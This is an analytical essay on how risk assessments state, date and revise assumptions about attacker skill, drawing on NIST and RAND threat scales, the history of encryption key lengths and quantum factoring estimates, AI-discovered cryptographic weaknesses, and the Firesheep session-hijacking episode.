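# Attacker-skill assumptions in threat models: how they are stated, dated and revised

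## What a skill assumption is and how it enters a risk assessment

A skill assumption is a premise about the expertise that an attacker needs or is likely to have. People who assess risks in computer security, biology and robotics regularly rely on such premises, usually to argue that an attack is unlikely because few people could carry it out. This reasoning is often sound at the time, but tools improve and knowledge spreads, and assessors who never wrote the premise down have no record of it to recheck.

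Many of these premises sit in risk registers, the tables in which organisations list what could go wrong and rate each item for likelihood and harm. An ordinary row might run:

> Outside attacker breaks into the customer database. Likelihood: 2 (possible but unlikely). Impact: severe. Rating: 19.

The row is invented, but the ratings follow guidance that New Zealand's government gives its agencies. In Digital.govt.nz's *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*, a likelihood of 2 means that an attacker needs "significant skills and resources" to exploit the weakness. New Zealand Government's *Risk Assessment Process Template* has a grid that turns each pair of likelihood and impact into a number from 1 to 25, and "possible but unlikely" with "severe" gives 19. The same break-in would rate 22 if it took moderate skill, 24 if it took minimal skill and 25 if it took none. Only the judgement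 about the attacker differs between these four cases, and nobody can recover that judgement from the number alone. An assessor using the same scale may also give a likelihood of 2 for a different reason, because the event seems likely to happen within three to five years.

The word "unlikely" in that row rests on several assumptions. The writer assumed that few people have the necessary skills but gave no figure, and a few hundred people worldwide would be very different from a few hundred thousand. The writer also assumed that most of these experts do not want to attack this database, and that nobody else has access to a tool that does the expert's work for them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect trained AI models from theft, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, observed that many methods of attack are more accessible than even some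 security experts realise. Their example was a $180 cable that gives its user full remote control of a device. At best, the writer's assumptions were all true on the day they filled in the row, which is undated.

Real risk registers can contain even less detail. DHSC's *The NHS COVID-19 app* (2020), the UK health department's data protection assessment for its contact-tracing app, has an entry, R009, for a cyber attack on the app's central database. The department scored the likelihood at 1 out of 5, defined on the accompanying scale as "This probably will never happen", and the impact at 5. The entry also lists the protections in place, including penetration testing (hired testers trying to break in) and oversight by the National Cyber Security Centre. The department accepted the risk. The entry doesn't mention an attacker or a level of skill. The likelihood score may have rested entirely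 on the protections, and the department kept a separate security risk register. But someone returning to R009 a year later could not have worked out from it what change in attackers' abilities should raise the likelihood score to 2.

### Threat model, likelihood and impact

A fuller assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what route and with what means. The usual reference in US government computing is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in September 2012. NIST treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact is the magnitude of the harm that an event would do. Likelihood always refers to some period, such as the next six months or the next year. When the threat is a person and not a storm or a disk failure, likelihood typically rests on the adversary's intent,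 capability and targeting. Organisations first estimate how likely somebody is to start the attack, then how likely an attack is to do harm once started, and combine the two estimates.

Skill is part of what NIST calls capability, which an AI system can increase. Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with the system, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools and information that the assessor assumes the person has without the system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers who make negligible or no use of AI as its baseline. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, because the same AI system may offer a large uplift over a textbook, less over a search engine, and hardly any over the AI system that came out six months before. A statement that a system gives "little uplift" therefore contains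 a skill assumption about what people could already do on the day of the comparison.

### Three places where skill enters

Skill affects how many people can attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much time and money it takes. Quantitative risk models treat factors like these separately. Murray and colleagues, for example, separately estimate the number of attackers, their attempts per year and their chance of success at each step. A risk register entry usually combines such factors.

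When most people say that an attack "would take an expert", they mean that the pool of people able to carry it out is small. Officials make such judgements routinely. *3S-Smart Software Solutions GmbH CODESYS V3 Products*, a 2018 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about flaws in industrial control software, has the words "low skill level to exploit" at the top. An operator reading that had to assume a wide pool. A "high skill" label is reassuring because the pool is small, but only for as long as the attack still requires that skill. People with a little skill generally outnumber people with a great deal, so a modest fall in the requirement can add many potential attackers.

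The chance of success is a separate matter and is easy to misread, because a successful attack can be likely even when each attacker is unlikely to succeed. When RAND asked experts to score the feasibility of various attacks from 1 to 5, each score referred to a single operation against an average technology company with only the most common defences. The researchers warned that where many such operations are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten attempts and about 63 per cent for a hundred.

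Time and money determine how many attempts attackers make. An expert may need days for work that would take a beginner months, unless the beginner pays to hire the expert. Cost estimates also depend on who the attacker is. RAND gave the example of an assessor who estimates that a certain software flaw would cost $500,000 to buy or develop. One more attack would cost far less for a state agency that already has the capability and can reuse it. A tool that only saves experts time can therefore raise the risk without increasing the number of capable attackers, because the same people can try more often. An assessor who looks only for successful beginners would miss this increase.

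### Skill and the other barriers

Expertise is one of several barriers to an attack, and removing one barrier does not remove the others. An attacker may also need materials, equipment, money and access to the target, and must want to carry out the attack and be willing to risk being caught.

Attacker skill and attacker access were separate barriers in a US government advisory on a flaw in an industrial computer made by Moxa, quoted by the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2016). According to the advisory, "Crafting a working exploit for this vulnerability would be difficult", and an attacker would also need root-level access, meaning full administrative control of the machine. If someone later published a program that made the exploit easy to craft, the skill barrier would be gone, but an attacker would still need root access. Moxa had discontinued the device and offered a workaround,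 but no software fix would follow, so owners who kept using it depended on the two barriers for longer than they would have if a fix had been released.

In other cases, skill was never the main obstacle. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts rate the ways an outsider might obtain an AI company's research secrets. The experts judged several of them feasible even for the least capable attackers, because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. They rated tampering with hardware on its way to the company as much less feasible for weak attackers, largely because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence on the ground, which instruction can't provide.

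Barriers can also stand in for one another. An attacker with money can buy skill, and an employee with a grudge may need little technical ability because they already have legitimate access. Attackers also respond to safeguards by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". An assessor who writes "significant skills and resources", as the New Zealand scale invites, therefore makes the rating harder to revise. If the skills become common but the resources stay scarce, whether a 2 should become a 3 depends on which of them was keeping attackers out, and the assessor has not recorded that.

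### The RAND scale of attackers

RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks by the overall capacity behind them, not by skill alone. It defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each including all the capabilities of the levels below it. The amounts given for each level are rough upper bounds for one operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
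| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no prior access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure without prior access, or an insider's access |
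| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various relevant professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

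The researchers knew that they were simplifying when they combined funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into one number. This makes attackers easy to compare and lets a defender decide whom to defend against, but the number cannot represent a change in expertise alone. If a new tool let one competent person do the work of ten experienced professionals, that person would meet part of the definition of OC3 but still lack the million dollars and the infrastructure. It is not obvious where on the scale such an operation would belong.

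OC1, the lowest level of the scale, covers everyone from people with no technical background to people with some professional expertise. A complete beginner could therefore gain a great deal of ability and still be at OC1. This makes the scale too coarse for questions about novices, meaning people with at most a basic technical background in the field.

The feasibility scores built on the scale are also skill assumptions, and unusually explicit ones. Of 38 methods of attack, RAND rated eight as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are what the researchers called a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not measurements, and the experts agreed more closely about the three weaker levels than about the two stronger ones. RAND also thought the threat might be greater than the scores implied, partly because most of the best-resourced attacks never become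 public. The researchers stated that a score "estimates current feasibility", which might change substantially over time for some methods.

### Dating an assumption

That remark about current feasibility is a first step towards a dated assumption, which is recorded with its date, its evidence, the tools attackers are assumed to have and the conditions under which it lapses. The invented register row might then read: "Likelihood 2 as of 1 March 2026. Two professional testers needed three weeks to get in. We assume attackers have the free software available on that date. This lapses if a public tool can carry out the attack unaided, or if someone without training succeeds." The rating is still 2, but a colleague who disagrees can now dispute the evidence, and one who reads the row two years later can check whether the assumption still holds.

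NIST has long advised that the validity of any risk assessment is "bounded in time", because threats and systems change. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, keeps a working copy of the NIST guidance titled *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*. It recommends that organisations make their assumptions explicit, including those about threat sources, so that others can repeat the assessment and compare results. But a general warning that assessments age is much weaker than a note of what would make a particular assessment wrong.

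An organisation can prompt itself to revisit a risk assessment with a fixed review date or a trigger. A fixed date applies whether or not anything has happened. New Zealand Government advice describes review this way, as scheduling regular checks on whether risks have changed. A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges the organisation to redo the assessment. DHSC used both for the COVID-19 app. It undertook to review how long it kept personal data at least every six months, and to revise the whole assessment if it changed how it processed that data.

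Each has an obvious weakness. With an annual review, a tool that appears the week after the meeting can circulate for most of a year before anyone reconsiders the rating. A trigger can prompt a review at once, but only if somebody chose the right event in advance and somebody is watching for it. The chosen event tends to be something the organisation controls. Under guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, an organisation that has already considered the relevant risks need not carry out a new assessment until there is a "significant change" in the nature, scope, context or purposes of its data processing. Nature, scope and purposes describe the organisation's own conduct. Only "context" might cover a new attackers' tool, and the tool would prompt a new assessment only if the organisation read the word that way.

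## Encryption key lengths: assumptions published with an end date

An attacker can decrypt a message by trying every possible key until one works, a method called brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker has to try half of them on average, so each added bit doubles the work. Because the search takes a lot of computing but very little insight, cryptographers can describe an attacker by budget, work out how much computing that budget buys, and estimate from the falling price of computing when a given key length will become too short.

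### The dispute over DES

The practice grew out of an argument about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted for its unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, published IBM's algorithm for comment in March 1975 and issued the standard in 1977, according to NIST's short history *Data Encryption Standard*.

The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman thought the 56-bit key was too short. In June 1977 they published a design for a search machine with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. It would test half of the 2⁵⁶ keys in about ten hours. They put its cost at $20 million, or roughly $5,000 per key over five years of use. They also expected the cost of computing to fall tenfold every five years, which would reduce the machine's price to $200,000 within ten years. Lenstra and Verheul's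 *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* lists the design at $20 million and 12 hours, and notes a 1980 correction to $50 million and two days, which makes each key ten times as expensive.

In 1976, NBS held a workshop on how someone might design a large computer to recover DES keys, with presentations on where computer architecture and semiconductors were heading. It then issued DES with a 56-bit key, subject to review every five years.

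In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994), Wiener described a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. He used only mature technology, so that nobody could accuse him of guessing about the future. In a story Lenstra and Verheul tell, someone at the conference where he first presented the design offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 15 per cent less. If the offer was serious, the published estimates were well behind what some people could already do.

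To settle how much a DES key search would cost, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, built a search machine in less than a year for less than $250,000. Government officials were still describing such a search as far more expensive. In July 1998 the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. It had covered about a quarter of the possible keys by then, so an average search would have taken a little under five days. Diffie and Hellman had expected a machine in this price range by about 1987. It arrived eleven years later and was about ten times slower than the one they had described.

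A demonstration of this kind doesn't retire a standard by itself. In his foreword to EFF's book about the machine (1998), Diffie predicted that people would go on using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment.

### Attackers sorted by budget

Two years before the EFF machine, seven cryptographers and computer scientists estimated which attackers could break which key lengths. Their report, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), gave each class of attacker a budget and calculated the search times from the price of chips on sale in late 1995. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, paid for the meeting that led to the report. Software companies had an interest in the result because US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, but the calculations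 are simple enough for a sceptic to redo.

| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker using spare computer time | Tiny | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Hacker with one programmable chip | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
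| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The table of attackers in the report by Blaze and colleagues has no separate column for expertise. They thought that anyone with "a modicum of computer expertise" and a few hundred dollars could attack a 40-bit key. Two French graduate students had just done so in a few days with their school's idle computers. Custom chips take serious engineering, but the report treats this as something a rich organisation buys.

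The 75-bit minimum follows from the last row. An agency with $300 million needs 12 seconds to recover a 56-bit key. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits, which multiplies the work by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. The agency would then need about 73 days per key, which the report gives as 70, and could recover only five keys a year. The cost per key would rise from $38 to about $20 million. The big company's time per key would rise from six minutes to six years.

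The 75-bit minimum was for 1995, but many secrets have to last longer. Blaze and colleagues wanted data to stay safe for 20 years, and assumed that the computing power available for a given price would double every 18 months. That allows 13.3 doublings in 20 years. Each doubling cancels one bit of key length, so they added 14 bits to get 89, and recommended at least 90.

This recommendation assumes an attacker with $300 million, computing power that doubles every 18 months and an end date of about 2015, and a reader in 2005 could check each of these separately. The report also assumes that no shortcut exists, so that brute force is the best attack available. It warns that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption" and that many would use keys at least twice as long as brute force alone requires, but it had no way to estimate when a shortcut might be found.

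### Lenstra and Verheul's model

In a 2001 journal article, Lenstra and Verheul turned this kind of calculation into a formula that readers could adjust. Key size in the formula depends on how long the information needs protection, how much security the user wants, how fast attackers' computing resources grow, and how fast cryptanalysis (the study of breaking ciphers) improves.

They avoided choosing an attacker. A user instead names the last year, *s*, in which they would have trusted DES. The default is 1982, five years after the standard came out, when its first review was due. Breaking DES took about 500,000 "Mips Years" of computing, a Mips Year being a year's work by a particular 1970s computer. If that much effort was out of reach for attackers of commercial systems in 1982, the amount out of reach in a later year *y* is

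500,000 × 2^(12(*y* − *s*)/*m*) × 2^(*t*(*y* − *s*)/*b*) Mips Years.

Here *m* is the number of months in which computing power doubles (18 by default) and *b* is the number of years in which attackers' budgets double (10). The switch *t* is normally 1, meaning that computing gets cheaper and so budgets matter. Taking logarithms gives the key length for a cipher that runs as fast as DES:

bits = 56 + (*y* − *s*)(12/*m* + *t*/*b*).

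With the default settings, the required key length grows by about 0.77 bits a year. The model gives 83 bits for 2016 and reaches 90 bits in 2026, about ten years later than Blaze and colleagues recommended in 1996. Both groups used an 18-month doubling time, but their results differ because Blaze and colleagues wanted to keep out an intelligence agency, while Lenstra and Verheul asked only for the protection that DES gave businesses in 1982. A company that trusted DES until 1995 can enter that year instead, which lowers its requirement for 2005 from 74 bits to 64.

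RSA, the most familiar public-key system, needs much longer keys because an attacker can factor a large number far faster than by trying every divisor. For RSA, the model also assumes that better mathematical methods halve the work of an attack every 18 months. Lenstra and Verheul based this rate on about 25 years of advances in factoring. By their main calculation, a 2048-bit RSA key is adequate until 2022. They also offered a version that compares the price of the attacker's equipment, because factoring seemed to need ordinary computers with plenty of memory, while cheap special-purpose chips can search for DES keys. In that version, the same key is adequate until 2030. The eight-year gap assumes that a stripped-down PC costs $100. If it cost $1,000, the gap would be ten years.

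The authors tested their rates against history. By scaling up the 1980 machine design, they calculated that $1 million would have bought a six-hour search in 1993, close to Wiener's 3.5 hours. The same method gave a 1998 machine about 24 times faster than EFF's, a gap they attributed to the small scale of EFF's project. They said their key sizes did not account for quantum computers, which would make every public-key system in the article insecure, and warned that "a single bright idea" could make any popular system much weaker than expected.

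### NIST's dated tables

NIST has used such estimates to set a schedule for US federal agencies. It rates algorithms by security strength, where a strength of *k* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ operations. The best known attack on 2048-bit RSA with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹¹² operations, so NIST rates that key at 112 bits (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026, *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*).

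NIST's SP 800-57 matches key sizes to security strengths, and strengths to calendar years. A companion publication, SP 800-131A, gives individual algorithms and key lengths a status, such as acceptable, deprecated (usable, but at some risk) or disallowed. Giry's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020) gives NIST's minimum strength for 2019 to 2030 as 112 bits, which means at least 2048 bits for RSA or 224 bits for elliptic curves. An engineer whose product is due to last until 2035 can see that 112 bits is not enough without knowing anything about attackers, because NIST has already used its assumptions about them to set the dates.

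Quantum computers needed a separate timetable, because longer keys are a poor defence against them. A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA numbers efficiently using Peter Shor's 1994 method. Żarski and colleagues list estimates of 1,399 error-corrected qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) for a 2048-bit key and 2,043 for a 3072-bit key, so a 50% longer key needs only about 46% more qubits. NIST is therefore replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist both quantum and conventional computers. It published the first three standards in August 2024. A 2024 NIST draft would deprecate the vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025).

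### Falling estimates for quantum attacks

In 2019, Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits, the error-prone hardware units that are combined to make a smaller number of reliable "logical" qubits. Gidney cut the estimate to under a million in 2025. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) lowered it to under 100,000 in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowered it to 22,593 in October.

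| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid, each qubit linked to its neighbours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Same error rate, but far more links between qubits |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | A different type of qubit |

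The first reduction is the most informative because Gidney kept every physical assumption from 2019, so the twentyfold drop came entirely from better arithmetic and error correction. The later figures are harder to compare. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the Pinnacle design links each qubit to ten others, and that its error-correcting codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. Gidney had written that he saw no way to achieve another tenfold reduction without changing the physical assumptions. Both 2026 results changed them, so neither proves him wrong. In *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, Xue and Covey (2026) spread the work over linked modules, which took only about 10 per cent longer than a single machine.

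Elliptic curves have followed the same course. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies* estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. The paper withheld its circuits but included a cryptographic proof that they had the stated properties. This was followed by a public competition to improve the main step, and Żarski and colleagues describe the rapid progress since then as partly AI-assisted.

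No existing machine comes close to any of these figures. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest devices in mid-2026 had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits.

The final date has not changed with the estimates. Gidney endorsed NIST's 2030 and 2035 deadlines even after cutting the requirement by a factor of twenty. He did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that also gave agencies until 2035 to finish. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order set earlier deadlines for the most important systems, 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031 for digital signatures. The new estimates may have influenced the order, but NIST's draft already included the 2030 deadline before any of them appeared.

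### Results found by AI

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported new attacks on two algorithms, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) stresses that neither attack affects a system in use. One target was HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports a key-recovery time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server for a small test version of HAWK. The scheme had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. The other target was AES, the successor to DES. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than an earlier one, but works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling and still needs an impractical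 amount of data.

Four more Anthropic papers followed on 30 November. One describes a new quantum attack on two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three support the security of the approach. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

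On 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. It left the new standards unchanged and suggested 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade was not yet possible. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

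OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will withhold their methods and switch their own systems by mid-2027. Other companies have moved their dates too. A newsletter by BagheeraAltered (2026), *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, reports that Cloudflare, a large internet services company, brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, and that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of elliptic-curve key in website certificates in March 2027.

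AI has removed one candidate standard and hastened several companies' plans, but it has not visibly changed any row in the government's dated tables. Outsiders cannot judge whether it should. As Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the government has not revealed which algorithms are affected. The companies have not disclosed whether an attack would need a quantum computer or what it would cost. Blaze and colleagues gave the reasons for their date, but most of the reasons for the new dates released in December 2026 have not been made public.

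### Why skill has no price trend

Key lengths can be published with an end date because the attacker's main resource is computing power. Anyone can look up what a chip costs and how many keys it tests, and the price of computing power fell steadily enough for decades to support a forecast. Mathematical progress is much less regular. Lenstra and Verheul could estimate a rate of progress for factoring because it had a long record of improvements. They had almost no such record for elliptic curves, so they published two columns of key sizes. For 2026, these give 170 bits if nobody makes progress and 205 bits if progress matches that on RSA. They also feared that any real advance would be fatal to elliptic-curve encryption, in which case neither key size would help.

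Skill is even harder to project. In an earlier version of *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul explained that organisations find it very difficult to identify their attackers and even harder to gauge their power. They therefore started from the amount of work needed to break DES, which had been enough protection in a known year, and scaled it up. Doing the same for expertise would require a unit of skill, a year in which a known amount of it was beyond attackers, and a rate of change. Computing has all three, but expertise has no agreed unit. The closest thing to a rate is the trend in AI systems' scores on hacking exercises, which measures what tools can do under test conditions but doesn't show who uses them.

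Computing power also adds up in a way that skill does not. Twice as many chips find a key in half the time, so an analyst can calculate the search time from a budget. But twenty beginners may never find a flaw that one specialist spots in an afternoon. Once the specialist publishes a program that exploits the flaw, all twenty can use it the same day. The skill required can therefore stay level for years and then drop suddenly, which no one could predict by extrapolating from the earlier years.

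Cryptographers can also allow for errors in their forecasts by using longer keys. Blaze and colleagues noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. An assessor who has called an attack unlikely because it takes an expert has no similar margin to add, and the defence may have to change if the estimate of skill is wrong.

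## Firesheep and the Kia and Hyundai thefts: skill barriers that fell before AI

In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that let people with no training take over strangers' accounts on Facebook, Twitter and other sites. About a decade later, short online videos taught American teenagers to steal certain Kia and Hyundai cars. Both weaknesses were old, but the add-on and the videos gave untrained people the means to exploit them. AI systems can now do the same for a much wider range of tasks.

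The companies may have misjudged their attackers, or they may have understood the weakness and left it unfixed because a fix would cost them money while other people bore the losses. In the second case, a better record of attackers' skill would have made little difference.

### Unencrypted sessions before Firesheep

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small file that identifies them on every later request. In 2010 most large sites encrypted the password but not the traffic that followed, so anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and use the account. HTTPS, which encrypts the whole session, had existed since 1994, and banks already relied on it.

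Specialists had discussed the flaw for years. In *Firesheep, a day later*, written partly with the security consultant Ian Gallagher, Butler traced papers and tools on the subject back to 2004 and listed more tools from 2007, 2008 and 2009. Each new tool drew some press coverage before people lost interest, and the tools' users were mostly technically minded. Mike Perry, who wrote the 2008 tool, had publicly described the attack and notified Google a year earlier, but recalled that "without a tool and a demonstration to back up my claims, nobody listened".

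Others warned specifically that the attack took little skill. In June 2009, 38 experts urged Google in an open letter to encrypt its services by default, warning that even unsophisticated attackers could steal users' data (Prince, 2009, *Google Considers Tightening Gmail Security*). Soghoian, who organised the letter, repeated the point early the next year in a law journal article, *Caught in the Cloud* (2010). By then, Soghoian wrote, free tools had reduced the attack to a few mouse clicks, and providers had known for several years how easy it was. In March 2010, Pamela Jones Harbour, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission speaking for herself, named Hotmail, Yahoo Mail, Flickr, Facebook and MySpace as exposed. She added that companies knew about both the flaws and "the ease with which they can be exploited" (Harbour, 2010, *Remarks Before Third FTC Exploring Privacy Roundtable*).

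Outsiders had thus put a worrying skill assumption in writing, with a date. Google had explained that encryption could make mail slower and that it left the choice to users. Facebook's spokesman, whom IT World Canada contacted after Harbour's speech, called encryption "a top priority". Somebody inside these companies may have reasoned that hijackers were too rare to matter, but neither company claimed in its public replies that few people could carry out the attack.

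### A million downloads and a slow response

Butler wanted to embarrass the sites into fixing the flaw. In his announcement, *Firesheep* (2010), he called it "a widely known problem that has been talked about to death" and said websites had ignored their responsibility for too long. He had expected moderate interest, but people downloaded the add-on more than 129,000 times in just over a day and 919,997 times by 9 December, according to slides by Butler and Gallagher (2010).

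These figures are weak evidence of how many accounts were hijacked. Some people downloaded the tool out of curiosity or to test their own accounts, and victims could not detect someone else using Firesheep on their connection, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) pointed out. The Office also agreed with Butler that the problem was not new and that he had simply made a more user-friendly tool.

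Critics questioned whether Butler should have released Firesheep at all, and Microsoft's anti-virus software began to flag it as a threat. In *Firesheep, a week later*, he answered that similar tools had existed for years, so Facebook and Twitter could not plead ignorance, and that a tool does not turn innocent people evil. His first point is well supported, but the second misses part of the objection, because a tool can also equip people who were already willing to hijack accounts but had not known how.

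Butler and Gallagher reported in *Firesheep, three weeks later* that GitHub, Slicehost, Dropbox and Pivotal Tracker, four of the roughly 25 sites that Firesheep could recognise, had already taken steps to protect their users. Hotmail also announced encryption, but users had to find the setting and turn it on.

The largest social networks took much longer. After Firesheep's release, a Facebook spokesperson said the company was testing encryption and hoped to offer it as an option "in the coming months", according to Adweek's *Facebook Admits it Can't Yet Protect Users from Firesheep*. Facebook introduced the option on 26 January 2011 (Rice, 2011, *Building More Secure Applications for Users*). About 35 per cent of users had adopted it when Facebook started switching everyone else over in November 2012, beginning in North America. On 31 July 2013, two years and nine months after Firesheep's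 release, Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) announced that the change was complete, apart from some mobile phones and networks that could not support it.

Twitter was faster. It added optional encryption in 2011 and made it the default almost sixteen months after Firesheep, on 13 February 2012 according to eWeek's *Twitter Enables HTTPS for All Users* (2012). Gmail users were already largely protected from the tool, because Google had encrypted their sessions by default in January 2010, seven months after the experts' letter. Google Docs and Calendar users still had to turn on encryption themselves when Soghoian was writing.

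### Cost, speed and who bore the loss

Soghoian blamed the delay on cost. Encrypted connections took more computing power. In his example, a server could handle 30,000 ordinary connections but only 5,000 encrypted ones. The providers had little reason to pay for the extra servers. Most of their users paid nothing, did not know about the risk and would not notice a break-in, since a thief can read someone's email while the owner goes on using it.

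His best evidence is the banks, which sent their customers' data over the same wireless networks, within reach of the same attackers, and encrypted all of it. US law typically capped a customer's liability for online fraud at $50, so the bank or merchant had to bear most of the loss. Google allowed only encrypted connections to its advertising accounts and its health records service, so it clearly knew how to encrypt connections for its other users.

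The expense itself is more doubtful, because Soghoian took his server figures from research about ten years old. Whitten replied for Google in *HTTPS security for web applications* (June 2009) that "the additional cost of offering HTTPS isn't holding us back", and that the company wanted to test whether encryption slowed Gmail down. Google's later measurements support her. After the switch, encryption took less than 1 per cent of the processing load on Gmail's front-end machines and needed no extra hardware, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook boosts security with SSL encryption*. Any company that still refused to adopt HTTPS in late 2010 because of server costs was relying on an outdated assumption about its defences.

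Facebook seems to have had other real difficulties. Setting up an encrypted connection could add 600 milliseconds for a user in Jakarta, compared with 40 in Vancouver, until the company rebuilt part of its network. Outside developers whose games and applications ran inside Facebook's pages also had to upgrade, and Facebook gave them 150 days. An interviewee in KQED's *Don't get hacked by Firesheep over open Wi-Fi* said that developers who spend five or ten years believing that unencrypted traffic is safe build that belief into their software, and that it is then hard to remove. These difficulties help explain why the work took so long once it had begun, but not why Facebook, founded in 2004, was still only testing encryption in 2010.

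Incentives therefore explain most of the delay, and ignorance of the flaw explains very little, at least for the largest companies. Firesheep probably worked by changing those incentives, because it informed users and journalists about an attack the companies already understood. It was one of several pressures. eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security* links Facebook's HTTPS option to events in Tunisia, where the authorities were believed to be deleting dissidents' accounts. According to eWeek's *Twitter Supports HTTPS Encryption to Bolster Security*, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to Twitter, Amazon and other sites about two weeks before Twitter introduced its own option.

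Yahoo did not announce default encryption until October 2013, on the day the public learned that the NSA was collecting address books from email services and was getting far more from Yahoo than from Google, which already encrypted. Schneier (2013), in *A Fraying of the Public/Private Surveillance Partnership*, saw this as part of a wider change in which companies had to expect their dealings with the agency to become public. Gupta (2017), in *The Market's Law of Privacy*, credits the spread of encryption across the rest of the web mostly to Google's decision in August 2014 to rank encrypted sites higher in its search results. None of these later pushes toward encryption depended on attackers becoming more numerous or more skilled.

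A dated assumption about attacker skill would have lapsed early here, perhaps in 2007, when the first easier tool appeared. But a lapsed assumption only helps if someone has to respond to it, and before Firesheep no one could make these companies respond.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Soghoian contrasted web accounts with cars. If cars came without locks, he wrote, owners would find their cars missing and demand locks from the dealer, so the market would soon supply them. The Kia and Hyundai thefts show that the market can take a long time to respond, even when every victim notices the loss.

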